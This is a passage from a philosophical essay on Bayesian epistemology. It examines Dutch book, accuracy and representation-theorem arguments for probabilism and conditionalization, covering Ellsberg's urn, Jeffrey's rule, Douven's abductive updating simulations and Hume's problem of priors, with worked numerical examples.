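Accuracy may also conflict with evidence. The philosopher Christopher Meacham discusses a worry of this kind that Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised in 2012. Suppose the person with the rain tickets knows that the chance of rain is exactly 0.75. The obvious correction is to keep her credence in rain at 0.75 and lower her credence in no rain from 0.30 to 0.25. But if it stayed dry, this would raise her inaccuracy from 1.0525 to 1.125. Every pair of credences that is more accurate than hers whether or not it rains includes a credence in rain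 below 0.75, which contradicts her evidence. The theorem shows that more accurate credences exist, but she can't use it to decide what to believe instead.

### Savage's theorem and Ellsberg's urn

Savage started from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He listed seven postulates for these preferences. The first requires that a person be able to rank any two acts and that her ranking be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that when she chooses between two acts, she ignore any state in which they have the same outcome.

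Savage derives a person's credences from these preferences. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it doesn't, she considers rain more probable than no rain. Comparing rain with finely graded events, such as the results of long series of coin tosses, gives a numerical probability for rain. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all seven postulates, she chooses as if she had a unique probability function and were maximizing the expected value of the outcomes to her.

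Transitivity has the best-known defence. Suppose someone prefers apple pie to cherry, cherry to apricot, and apricot to apple. She starts with apricot pie, pays $1 to swap it for cherry, another to swap that for apple, and another to return to apricot, and is $3 poorer with the same pie. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton borrows the philosopher Patrick Maher's reply that a sensible person thinks about which trades will come next and can avoid the loss by refusing to trade. This is true, but most people who found such a circle in their preferences would probably want to revise them even if nobody offered a trade.

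The sure-thing principle is harder to defend. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person who will draw one ball chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
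| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 (red) to bet 2 (black), and bet 4 (black or yellow) to bet 3 (red or yellow). No single probability function fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and since yellow appears on both sides, that black is more probable than red. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses in bets 1 and 2 and wins in bets 3 and 4, so it should not affect either choice.

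People who make the common choices usually keep them after someone explains the contradiction, and some theorists think they are right to. The people choosing know the chance of winning bets 1 and 4 but have little information about bets 2 and 3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning will make both common choices, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 (1/3 against 0) and bet 4 to bet 3 (2/3 against 1/3). She can do this without being confused, because she is treating her ignorance about the black and yellow balls as a reason for caution. A single probability function would represent that ignorance in the same way as knowledge that there are 30 of each.

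A defender of Savage can reply that her caution costs money, but this reply relies on the Package Principle again. Suppose she will pay $1 to swap bet 2 for bet 1, and $1 to swap bet 3 for bet 4, with all the bets on the same draw. Bets 1 and 4 together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do bets 2 and 3, so she has paid $2 to exchange one certain $100 for another. She loses this money only if she considers each swap separately. If she adds the bets together before choosing, she can be cautious about single bets and still refuse to pay.

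### Imprecise probabilities and small worlds

One response to the urn is to use the imprecise probabilities that Norton criticised. Every probability function in the set would give red a probability of 1/3, but some would give black a probability near 0 and others near 2/3. The statistician Peter Walley described a person with imprecise probabilities by two betting rates, the highest at which she will bet on an event and the lowest at which she will bet against it. For example, she might pay up to $60 for a $100 ticket on rain but sell one only for $80 or more. This gap does not expose her to a Dutch book. Walley criticised what he called "the Bayesian dogma of precision" and thought that people with little information ought to leave a gap between the two rates.

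Imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, preserve much of probabilism because every function in the set obeys the axioms. They also make learning harder. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin starts with a set of priors, each equivalent to having already seen ten tosses, with the number of heads ranging from zero to ten. Her credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1. After 90 heads in 100 real tosses, it ranges only from 0.82 to 0.91. But ten is an arbitrary choice. If she includes priors equivalent to any number of earlier tosses, however large, her credence still ranges from 0 to 1 no matter how many tosses she sees. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) argues that this problem is more general than people had realised. He thinks it is hard to avoid without giving up the main reason for imprecise probabilities, that beliefs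 should be no more precise than the evidence warrants.

Savage himself had reservations about applying his theory to everything. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook needs to consider only two states of the world and a few acts. Savage called such a limited problem a small world. He thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to choose a policy for a whole life by considering every state in complete detail, and said people could not even plan a picnic that way. He admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing a suitable small world and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

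Many economists have been less cautious. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) describe the standard approach in economics, which is to assume a "Grand State Space" whose states settle every relevant question, including every observation anyone could ever make. Inductive inference is then just Bayesian updating, so economists who use this approach in effect adopt the induction claim as a modelling assumption.

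Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler accept probabilities for limited problems, especially if someone has met similar problems before. They don't see how anyone could rationally assign probabilities to the Grand State Space, where the description of the states already includes everything a person could learn. Her prior must therefore represent what she believed before she had any of this information, when she had nothing to base it on. They conclude that Savage's axioms are not necessary for rational belief, since a reasonable person may lack the information to form a prior. The theory also doesn't explain how a person who wanted to become Bayesian could do so.

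A Bayesian could answer that Savage's theorem states an ideal, and that an ideal doesn't have to be achievable. That addresses the complaint that the calculation is too long, but Gilboa and his colleagues also object that even someone with unlimited time would have no grounds for choosing one prior on the grand space rather than another. Subjective Bayesians would say that she doesn't need grounds, so the remaining disagreement is about whether rational beliefs have to be based on something.

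### Plausibilities that behave like probabilities

The physicist Richard Cox, and later Jaynes, tried to derive the axioms without mentioning bets, accuracy or preferences. They looked for conditions that any sensible measure of plausibility should meet, and settled on three:

1. The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a real number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
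3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is assumed.

A person can calculate the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining A with B first or B with C first, and consistency requires that she get the same answer both ways. Given some assumptions about smoothness, this requirement and a similar one for "not" imply that her plausibilities are probabilities or that she can rescale them into probabilities.

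Because Cox's theorem allows degrees of belief to be rescaled, it rules out fewer sets of beliefs than the Dutch book argument does. Suppose someone rates heads and tails at 0.25 each, on a scale where certainty is 1. She may be using the squares of the usual probabilities, in which case taking square roots gives 0.5 for each. Ratings of 0.75 for rain and 0.30 for no rain could also be consistent, since raising both to the power of 1.09 gives about 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1. Cox could object only if her other ratings did not fit the same scale.

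Norton finds the three conditions no more obvious than the axioms. Jaynes said that a reasoning robot must represent plausibility physically, and therefore with real numbers, but computers can represent many other things. Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of propositions may not be comparable in probability. Walley's two betting rates violate the second condition, since a person's lower rate for rain does not determine her lower rate for no rain.

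In *Quantifying Rational Belief*, Caticha (2009) tries to answer these objections with a new derivation. He accepts that a single number can't express everything about a person's relation to a proposition, but thinks it can express how strongly she should believe it, because strength of belief is an intensity, which by definition can only be greater or smaller. He also drops the condition about "not" and works from the logical properties of "or" and "and". For example, "A or B, or C" means the same as "A, or B or C", so both should have the same plausibility. This derivation needs fewer controversial assumptions, but it keeps the first one. Someone who knows nothing about the black balls in Ellsberg's urn might say that she can't compare black with red, but calling belief an intensity assumes that she can.

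The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's original proof. With finitely many propositions, only finitely many combinations of plausibilities occur, and the rule for combining plausibilities has to be consistent only for those. Halpern used this freedom to construct a finite example that satisfies Cox's conditions, as he interpreted them, but whose plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

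Caticha doesn't dispute the example, but replies that Cox wanted one method of reasoning for all people and all subjects. People with different information would assign different plausibilities, so the rule has to be consistent for every possible combination. This is a good reply if the aim is a universal method. But Norton denies that there is one, so the reply gives him no reason to change his mind.

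### Whether the proofs are circular

Norton believes that every proof that rational beliefs must obey the probability axioms is circular, including any not yet devised. In *Why Not Bayes*, he argues that whether beliefs or degrees of support have to be probabilities is a contingent matter. The conclusion of a valid deduction is never logically stronger than its premises, so the premises of such a proof must already contain the conclusion in some form. He adds that anyone who wants to minimise the risk of error should assume probabilism directly, since the premises can't be more likely to be true than the conclusion.

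This reasoning would also rule out good arguments. Suppose a teacher doubts that any two pupils at her school share a birthday. A colleague counts 400 pupils and notes that a year has at most 366 days. The conclusion that two pupils share a birthday is contingent, and the premises are logically stronger than it is. Yet the teacher has learned something, because she can check the number of pupils more easily than she can compare all their birthdays. It would be odd to tell her to assume the conclusion and skip the counting. A valid proof can persuade someone if its premises are more evident to her than its conclusion was.

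Norton says that any benefit from such a proof is psychological. In one sense it is, since a perfectly coherent person would already have seen what followed from the number of pupils. But people are not perfectly coherent, and they often learn what they are committed to by working through proofs.

His argument that the assumption of fair betting prices already contains the probability axioms also fails. He reasons that if someone repeats a bet many times, the price at which she does equally well on either side is the frequency with which the proposition is true, and frequencies obey the axioms. But the Dutch book argument is about prices that a person considers fair, and these can violate the axioms. The person with the rain tickets sincerely considers $75 and $30 fair, and the argument is supposed to show her that she is mistaken.

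The premises therefore have to be judged one at a time, because some are much more evident than others. The claim that nobody should be more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems at least as evident as probabilism, and to most people so does the transitivity of preference. It is much less evident that everyone should have an exact fair price for every bet, a ranking of any two acts, or a single number for the plausibility of every proposition, yet each of the four proofs depends on an assumption of this kind. If a person already has precise credences and uses them to make decisions, the proofs give that person good reason to make them coherent. They do not show that it is irrational to have no precise credence about the black balls.

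### Coherent people with irrational beliefs

Even if all four proofs succeeded, they would show only that rational beliefs are coherent. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that coherent beliefs need not be rational. They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise the importance of his ideas. His choices may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and colleagues think we should regard him as delusional.

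They think economists overlooked this by treating beliefs like tastes. Nobody is irrational for liking the smell of tobacco, but someone who believes that smoking doesn't harm health is ignoring evidence. He won't find the mistake by checking whether this belief is consistent with his others.

A subjective Bayesian could say that "rational" just means coherent, and that the student has some other fault, such as arrogance or poor judgment. Howson argued similarly about the doubter who was unmoved by the Lockerbie evidence. This definition makes the rationality claim easier to defend, but only by leaving out most of what people want to know when they ask whether a belief is rational.

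The example does not require certainty. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.99 that the moon landings were faked and 0.01 that they were real. He expects NASA to deny the fraud whether or not there was one, so its denials leave his credences unchanged. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, and no other credences would be more accurate than his in both the case where the landings were faked and the case where they were real. His preferences can satisfy Savage's postulates, and his plausibilities can meet Cox's conditions. His neighbour has a credence of 0.02 that the landings were faked and 0.99 that they were real. These sum to 1.01, so a bookmaker could sell her a $100 bet on each possibility for a total of $101, and she would lose $1 either way. But the landings were real, so her inaccuracy on the squared measure is 0.0005, while his is 1.96.

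## Whether rational beliefs must change by conditionalization

In 1967, Ian Hacking pointed out that the probability axioms only relate credences that a person has at the same time. The man who is 99% confident that the moon landings were faked could therefore wake up tomorrow 99% confident that they were real, having learned nothing overnight, and still be coherent on both days. Or suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in H given E, and then learns E. Neither the axioms nor Bayes' theorem, which follows from them, requires her to adopt a credence of 0.8 in H. She could give up her old conditional credence instead. The induction and rationality claims are both largely about learning, so they need a separate argument for conditionalization.

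### Bets before and after the evidence

The best-known argument that rational beliefs must change by conditionalization extends the Dutch book argument to bets made at two different times. David Lewis presented it in a seminar at Princeton in the 1970s. Paul Teller published it in 1973, and Lewis's own version appeared only in 1999.

Suppose a merchant has bought a roll of cloth without seeing it. Her credence that it is green is 0.5. Her credence that it will sell this week is 0.8 if it is green and 0.3 if it is not. By conditionalization, she should have a credence of 0.8 in a sale if she learns that the cloth is green. But she distrusts her optimism and plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 instead. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her three trades, each at a price she will consider fair at the time.

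| Trade | Cloth is green | Cloth is not green |
|---|---|---|
| Today she pays $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the cloth sells, with a refund if it is not green | −$80, and she holds the ticket | $0 |
| Today she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the cloth is green | +$15 | −$15 |
| If she learns that it is green, she sells a $100 ticket on a sale for $50 | +$50, and she owes on the ticket | no trade |
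| Total | −$15 | −$15 |

If the cloth is green, the ticket she holds and the ticket she sold cancel out whether or not the cloth sells. If she had instead planned to adopt a credence of 0.9, the bookmaker could have bought the ticket on a sale from her for $80 today and sold it back to her for $90 after learning that the cloth was green. By also selling her a $10 ticket on green for $5, he would have made sure that she lost $5 whatever the color.

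The bookmaker has to know in advance what the merchant will do. If she has made no plan, he has nothing to exploit, even if she ends up with a credence of 0.5. The argument therefore counts against planning to update in some way other than conditionalization, but it does not show that everyone must have a plan.

### Plans that make beliefs more accurate

*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs, 2018) describes a 2006 proof by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that does not involve money. Before the evidence arrives, a person compares plans for what to believe in response to each thing she might learn. She uses her present credences to calculate each plan's expected inaccuracy. Greaves and Wallace proved that if the measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper, she will expect conditionalizing to leave her least inaccurate.

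When the merchant considers what to believe if the cloth is green, only the possibilities in which it is green matter. Among those, she thinks a sale is four times as probable as no sale, so she expects credences in the same proportion to score best on a strictly proper measure. Suppose she adds up the squared errors of her credences that the cloth is green and sells, that it is green and does not sell, and that it is not green. If it is green, she expects a total error of 0.32 with a credence of 0.8 in a sale, and 0.50 with a credence of 0.5.

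Peter Brown had proved a practical counterpart in 1976. Whatever decision the merchant will face after seeing the cloth, she expects to choose at least as well by conditionalizing as by following any other plan. For every other plan, there is also some decision in which she expects to choose better by conditionalizing.

Both proofs use the merchant's own prior to compare the plans. Pettigrew and Briggs object that choosing something with a low expected value, such as a lottery ticket, may be unwise but is not inconsistent. Some decision theorists also think a rational person can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and so need not maximise expected value. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore assess a prior and a plan together, by adding the inaccuracy of a person's credences before and after the evidence. If the plan differs from conditionalizing on the prior, some other prior and plan would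 have a lower total inaccuracy in every possible case.

The merchant's prior probabilities are 0.4 for "green and sells", 0.1 for "green and does not sell" and 0.5 for "not green". Suppose she had instead started with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and planned to conditionalize. Under that plan, her credence in a sale would be 0.6 after learning that the cloth is green.

| What happens | Total inaccuracy of her prior and plan | Total inaccuracy of the alternative |
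|---|---|---|
| Green and sells | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Green and does not sell | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Not green | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Michael Nielsen later showed that one part of the original theorem was false, but a corrected version still supports the argument.

The alternative in the table changes the merchant's prior. The theorem implies that her prior and her plan don't fit together, but not which she should change. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. He would have more money if he had done neither, but selling wasn't irrational. Similarly, if the merchant decides that her old credence of 0.8 was foolish, the argument doesn't require her to act on it. This is a serious gap, because the usual rule tells people to update from the prior they actually had.

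### What the arguments assume

The arguments assume that the merchant can list in advance everything she might learn, and that she will become certain of exactly one item on the list. They also have to assume that she keeps to her plan in order to get from a norm about plans to a norm about what she should believe after seeing the cloth. Pettigrew and Briggs point out that her old credences leave out something she now knows, so it isn't obvious why they should still determine what she believes.

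As Pettigrew (2020) explains, Michael Rescorla noticed a further assumption, that whatever the merchant becomes certain of is true. Suppose she becomes certain that the cloth is green when it is blue. She gets her $80 back and loses $15 on the second trade. If the cloth then fails to sell, she keeps the $50 from the third trade and ends up $35 ahead, so her loss is no longer guaranteed. Rescorla devised a betting argument that allows for false certainties, and Pettigrew extended the accuracy argument in the same way.

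Sometimes people change their beliefs without any new evidence. Einstein rightly became more confident in general relativity when he worked out that it entailed the long-known drift of Mercury's orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Earman thought this was a problem for conditionalization itself. The rule either forbids all changes without new evidence, including Einstein's, or doesn't apply to them, in which case it lets someone reverse his opinion about the moon landings overnight. Probabilism in its usual form can't count the entailment as something Einstein learned, because it required him to be certain of it all along.

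### Learning from a glimpse

Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, called himself a Bayesian but acknowledged that he did not meet the definitions used by several other philosophers, including Hacking. He rejected the assumption that people learn from experience by becoming certain of something.

In one of Jeffrey's own examples, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose the merchant does this, and her credence that the cloth is green rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She can't conditionalize on "the cloth is green", because she is not certain of it. Jeffrey's rule is to average her old conditional credences, weighted by her new credences in E and not-E:

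P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

Here H is "the cloth will sell" and E is "the cloth is green". Her new credence in a sale is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65, up from 0.55 before she looked. If the glimpse had made her certain of E, the rule would have given the same result as ordinary conditionalization. The rule assumes that the glimpse did not change how likely she thinks the cloth is to sell if it is green, or if it is not.

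Without that assumption, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, found that minimising expected inaccuracy leads to a different rule. It adds the same amount to the merchant's credence in every possibility where the cloth is green, and subtracts the same amount from every one where it is not. Her credence in a sale then stays at 0.55, although she is now more confident that the cloth is green and still thinks green cloth sells better. Most people would trust Jeffrey's rule over this application of the accuracy argument.

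The philosopher C. I. Lewis had written that "if anything is to be probable then something must be certain". Jeffrey answered that it was "probabilities all the way down", a position he called radical probabilism. This position weakens the claim that Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction and rationality, because neither the merchant's prior nor Jeffrey's rule determines the figure of 0.7. A colleague with the same prior could look at the cloth in the same light and become 90% confident that it was green, which would give him a credence of 0.75 in a sale. Both would have followed the rule, even if one of them is a poor judge of colour, because that mistake comes before the calculation.

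A stricter Bayesian could tell the merchant to conditionalize on a proposition about her experience, such as "the cloth looked greenish by candlelight". But she would have needed to anticipate that experience and decide how probable it was given each colour, and people often can't put into words what they have seen. Jaynes dismissed Jeffrey's rule as "ad hockery". The betting argument doesn't single out the rule, because other ways of responding to uncertain evidence also avoid a Dutch book.

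### A bonus for the best explanation

People often believe a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. In *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, Dellsén (2024) uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. Scientists concluded that smoking causes the disease partly because that would explain why so many more smokers than non-smokers get it.

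One way to turn this into a rule for credences is to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, add a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence so far, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose an urn contains either two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet, with equal priors, and someone draws a violet ball. Under conditionalization, her credence that most of the balls are violet should be 0.67. With a bonus of 0.1, it would be 0.72.

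In 1989, Bas van Fraassen used Lewis's argument against such rules, since anyone who plans to follow one is open to a sure loss, like the merchant. Igor Douven has defended the rules, most fully in *The Art of Abduction* (2022). He pointed out that a person could get the same posteriors by starting with a different prior and conditionalizing. But if she treated the two colours alike, this prior would have to give a violet ball a probability of 0.72 on the hypothesis that two of the three balls are violet. That is hard to defend when she knows she is drawing at random.

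Douven also argued that people can refuse the bets that would ruin them, and that a rule's advantages might outweigh its exposure to a very unusual series of bets. Reviewing the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Davey connects the refusal to bet with the idea that people may settle for what is good enough instead of looking for the best option. He complains that Douven never directly addresses whether updating in this way is rational.

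To show the advantages, Douven simulated coins whose chance of heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. Two reasoners gave these eleven hypotheses equal priors and saw the same tosses. One conditionalized, and the other added a bonus for the hypothesis that made the tosses so far most probable. For each coin, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. He recorded the toss at which each reasoner's credence in the truth first rose above 0.9, and the toss after which it stayed above 0.9 for the rest of the sequence. For every coin, the most likely toss in both cases came earlier for the reasoner who added the bonus.

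If a coin always lands heads, the reasoner who conditionalizes needs 22 heads in a row before her credence that it does exceeds 0.9, while the reasoner with a bonus of 0.1 needs only eight. But a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads also lands heads on its first eight tosses about 43% of the time. When that happens, the reasoner with the bonus is more than 90% confident that the coin always lands heads, which is false, while the one who conditionalizes is only about 60% confident.

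Douven also compared their accuracy over sequences of 1,000 tosses, checking the Brier score after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. At each point, the reasoner with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate of the two, whichever coin they were watching. However, her lead was usually small, and the gap was much larger when she was behind, so her expected accuracy was worse.

The urn with three balls shows how this can happen. A single draw matches the majority colour two times in three. When it does, the reasoner with the bonus has a squared error of 0.077 in her credence about the majority, compared with 0.111 for the one who conditionalizes. When it doesn't, her error is 0.522, compared with 0.444. Her average error is therefore 0.225, which is higher than the conditionalizer's 0.222.

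Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time, even if average accuracy is worse. Richard Pettigrew answers with the example of a drug that is equally likely to help a patient very slightly, help them slightly, or harm them terribly. The drug does better than no treatment in two cases out of three, but few doctors would prescribe it. He adds that the dominance argument does not depend on averages, so it applies even to people who reject expected value as a standard.

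Pettigrew also doubts that Douven's measure of speed is worth much. Suppose someone doesn't change her beliefs during the first nine tosses. At the tenth, she becomes certain that the chance of heads is exactly the proportion of heads so far, and never changes her mind again. If she ever reaches the truth, she reaches it at the tenth toss, which counts as fast by this measure, but her method is terrible.

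Douven argues that speed matters because a medical researcher would want to announce a new treatment before her competitors do. But she would also want to avoid announcing one that doesn't work. If she knows how bad each mistake would be, she can work out how confident she needs to be before announcing. By Brown's theorem, she should expect to make that decision best by conditionalizing.

In 2017, Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members updated on their own evidence and then averaged their credences with those of members who held similar opinions. For most of the hypotheses they tested, some version of the rule with a bonus led to lower average inaccuracy than conditionalization. Pettigrew objects that the Bayesians in these groups were only partly Bayesian, because they conditionalized on the tosses but not on other people's opinions, which a consistent Bayesian would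 also treat as evidence.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Art of Abduction* questions whether the simulations are about explanation. The hypotheses about the coin are equally simple and broad, and differ only in how well they fit the tosses. The "best explanation" is therefore just the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which conditionalization already favors. If so, Douven's results show the effects of giving likelihood more weight than Bayes' theorem does, and it isn't clear that they carry over to choices between real scientific explanations.

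### Explanation within Bayesian updating

Many philosophers think that explanatory reasoning needs no bonus, because it can influence the priors and likelihoods. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. This could explain the higher rate of cancer among smokers, but so could the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. A Bayesian who thought the gene a contrived explanation could give it a lower prior. The hypotheses also differ in their likelihoods for other evidence. People who give up smoking have a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continue, which is to be expected if smoking causes cancer, but Fisher's gene gives no obvious reason to expect it.

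Subjective Bayesians allow priors that favour better explanations but don't require them. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has pointed out that objective Bayesians could require everyone to choose such priors. Either way, credences still change by conditionalization. But judging which explanations are better is then inductive reasoning that comes before any updating. This counts against the claim that Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction, but not against conditionalization.

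Others treat inference to the best explanation as a shortcut. Scientists rarely have the figures or the time to calculate a posterior for every hypothesis, and they can often judge more easily which one explains the evidence best. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that such judgments mainly help scientists find the most probable explanation available, which they can then adopt as a working hypothesis. He thinks expecting more from the shortcut is too ambitious. A doctor who used it in the 1950s could have decided to investigate smoking before Fisher's gene without an exact credence in either.

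## Whether Bayesian updating answers Hume without a justified prior

Hume asked why anyone should expect the unobserved to resemble the observed. Suppose the arguments for conditionalization succeed, so everyone ought to update that way. An example with two birds shows how much this helps to answer his question.

### Two ravens

Ada, Ben and Clara are about to see two ravens, each either black or white. BW means that the first raven is black and the second white, and likewise for BB, WB and WW. All three have coherent priors and conditionalize when the first raven turns out to be black.

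| | BB | BW | WB | WW | Second raven black: credence before | Second raven black: credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clara | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

None of them favoured a colour at first. Ada thought the ravens would probably match, Ben thought their colours were unrelated, and Clara thought they would probably differ, perhaps because she believes zoos tend to show one of each. After seeing the same black raven, Ada is more confident that the next one will be black, Ben is as confident as before, and Clara is less confident. Only Ada has done what people ordinarily call induction, but all three have followed the Bayesian norms.

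*Beliefs About the Unobserved* (de Canson 2020) explains why this happens, using a similar example about loaves of bread. The first raven rules out WB and WW, and conditionalization preserves the ratio between Ada's credences in BB and BW. She was twice as confident in BB as in BW before she saw any ravens, and she still is. The second raven's colour now depends entirely on which of the two is true. De Canson concludes that the arguments for conditionalization have made no progress on Hume's problem. This is right about justification, though it is too strong if it means that the rule does nothing, since Ada's credence in a second black raven did rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If someone asks Ada why she expects another black raven, she can only mention the first raven and her prior, and Clara can defend the opposite expectation in the same way.

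Philosophers often treat this as a puzzle about what to believe before having any evidence, the state of David Lewis's imagined "superbaby". De Canson argues that an adult with a lifetime of evidence faces the same problem. The adult's evidence has ruled out many possibilities, but it can't favour any of those that remain over the others, so she still needs a reason for her relative confidence in them.

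### The probability of a law

Ada's prior is the one that Laplace's uniform prior implies for two trials, so her 2/3 is the rule of succession at work. For laws of nature, even this prior gives a disappointing result. After n sunrises in a row, the probability that the sun will also rise on each of the next m days is

(n+1) / (n+m+1)

After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, another tomorrow is practically certain, but the probability that the sun will rise every day for another five thousand years is only about 1/2. The probability falls towards 0 as the run gets longer. "The sun will always rise" therefore has a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can change that, because conditionalization multiplies credences and any multiple of zero is zero.

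Jeffreys put half of the prior probability directly on the law because he thought scientists do come to accept laws. Costa calculates that n sunrises then multiply the odds on the law by n+1. Any other positive starting weight gives the same multiplier, but the final odds after Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises depend heavily on the weight chosen.

| Prior weight on "the sun will always rise" | Probability after 1,826,213 sunrises |
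|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.9999995 |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.9995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 |

The record of sunrises doesn't determine how much prior weight to give a law or, as with the green and grue emeralds, which law should get it. Someone could put half of her prior on "the sun will rise every day until the year 3000 and never again", and the same sunrises would make her just as confident of that law.

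### Where the prior might come from

Subjective Bayesians accept all three people's priors. Howson, who treats priors as premises that logic can't supply, considers this a merit. He argues that if Hume was right, a sound theory of uncertainty must not fix how probable any claim about the unobserved is, and he offers "a logic of induction which does not justify induction". He adds that our usual inductive assumptions may well be reliable, and that Darwin's theory suggests they mostly are. But anyone who believes Darwin's theory on the evidence has already used those assumptions.

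Another subjectivist reply is that disagreements about priors fade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorems showing that two people who meet certain conditions must be certain that their opinions will merge as they share more evidence. Suppose Ada goes on using the rule of succession, while a more cautious friend starts as if she had already seen 50 black ravens and 50 white ones. After one black raven, their credences that the next will be black are 0.67 and 0.50. After a thousand, they are 0.999 and 0.95. But if Ben treats every raven as a separate toss of a fair coin, he will still be at 0.5. The theorems do not cover him and Ada, because they disagree about what has probability zero. He is certain that the proportion of black ravens will settle at exactly one half, an outcome to which Ada gives probability zero.

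A subjectivist therefore has to give up part of the induction claim. If she says that Clara's inference was as good as Ada's, she no longer means by "good induction" what most people mean. If she says that Ada reasoned better, something other than coherence and updating must explain why. De Canson thinks subjectivists should admit that their view is a form of inductive scepticism, since it implies that no coherent opinion about the unobserved is better justified than any other. She also thinks the view is "unfortunately true".

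Objective Bayesians want a rule that selects the right prior. One candidate is the principle of indifference, but the prior it selects depends on which possibilities a person treats as equally likely. If she spreads her credence evenly over the four possible color sequences, she gets Ben's prior and learns nothing about the second raven from the first. If she spreads it evenly over the number of black ravens (none, one or two), and then splits the third assigned to one black raven equally between BW and WB, she gets Ada's. The wine and water example raises the same problem, but here one of the priors also rules out learning.

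Maximum entropy has the same difficulty. Applied to the four possibilities with no other information, it also gives Ben's prior. If a zookeeper adds that, on average, 90% of such ravens are black, the most spread-out distribution that fits this makes each raven black with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Seeing that the first is black therefore leaves the credence for the second at 0.9. An objective Bayesian can learn about one raven from another only if she applies her principle to the unknown proportion of black ravens, which maximum entropy doesn't require.

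The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference. He argues that in puzzles like the wine and water, the evidence can't be neutral in both ways, so at least one judgment of neutrality was mistaken before any probabilities were assigned. Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for the right judgment in physical symmetries, such as the requirement that changing the units should make no difference. White's defence may save the principle, but then the important step in choosing a prior is a judgment about evidence that the principle doesn't supply.

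Whether a preference for simple hypotheses favours Ada depends on vocabulary. In ordinary English it might, since "both ravens are the same colour" seems simpler than "the ravens are different colours". But we could call a raven "blite" if it is the first and black, or the second and white. BW then means that both ravens are blite, and WB means that neither is. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the number of blite ravens gets Clara's prior. Most people find "blite" contrived, but the rules of probability apply to it as they do to any other word. Solomonoff's prior similarly depends on the choice of programming language.

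Carnap worked from the 1940s until his death in 1970 on further axioms to settle such matters. One axiom is that swapping the names of two individuals makes no difference, so BW and WB must have the same probability. Ada, Ben and Clara all satisfy it. Excluding Ben and Clara takes another axiom, that seeing a result makes future results of the same kind more probable. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, discusses an objection by Wesley Salmon, who pointed out that separate events are logically independent, and that if a logic of induction respects this, one raven can't be evidence about the next. That principle leads to Ben's prior and contradicts Carnap's axiom about learning. Carnap's colleague John Kemeny replied that a single system need not include both principles, and Groves agrees. This answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why anyone should choose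 the system with the learning axiom.

Even the people who choose it have a further choice. In 1952, Carnap described a family of rules that differ in one number, λ. After k black ravens out of n, the credence that the next is black is

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ)

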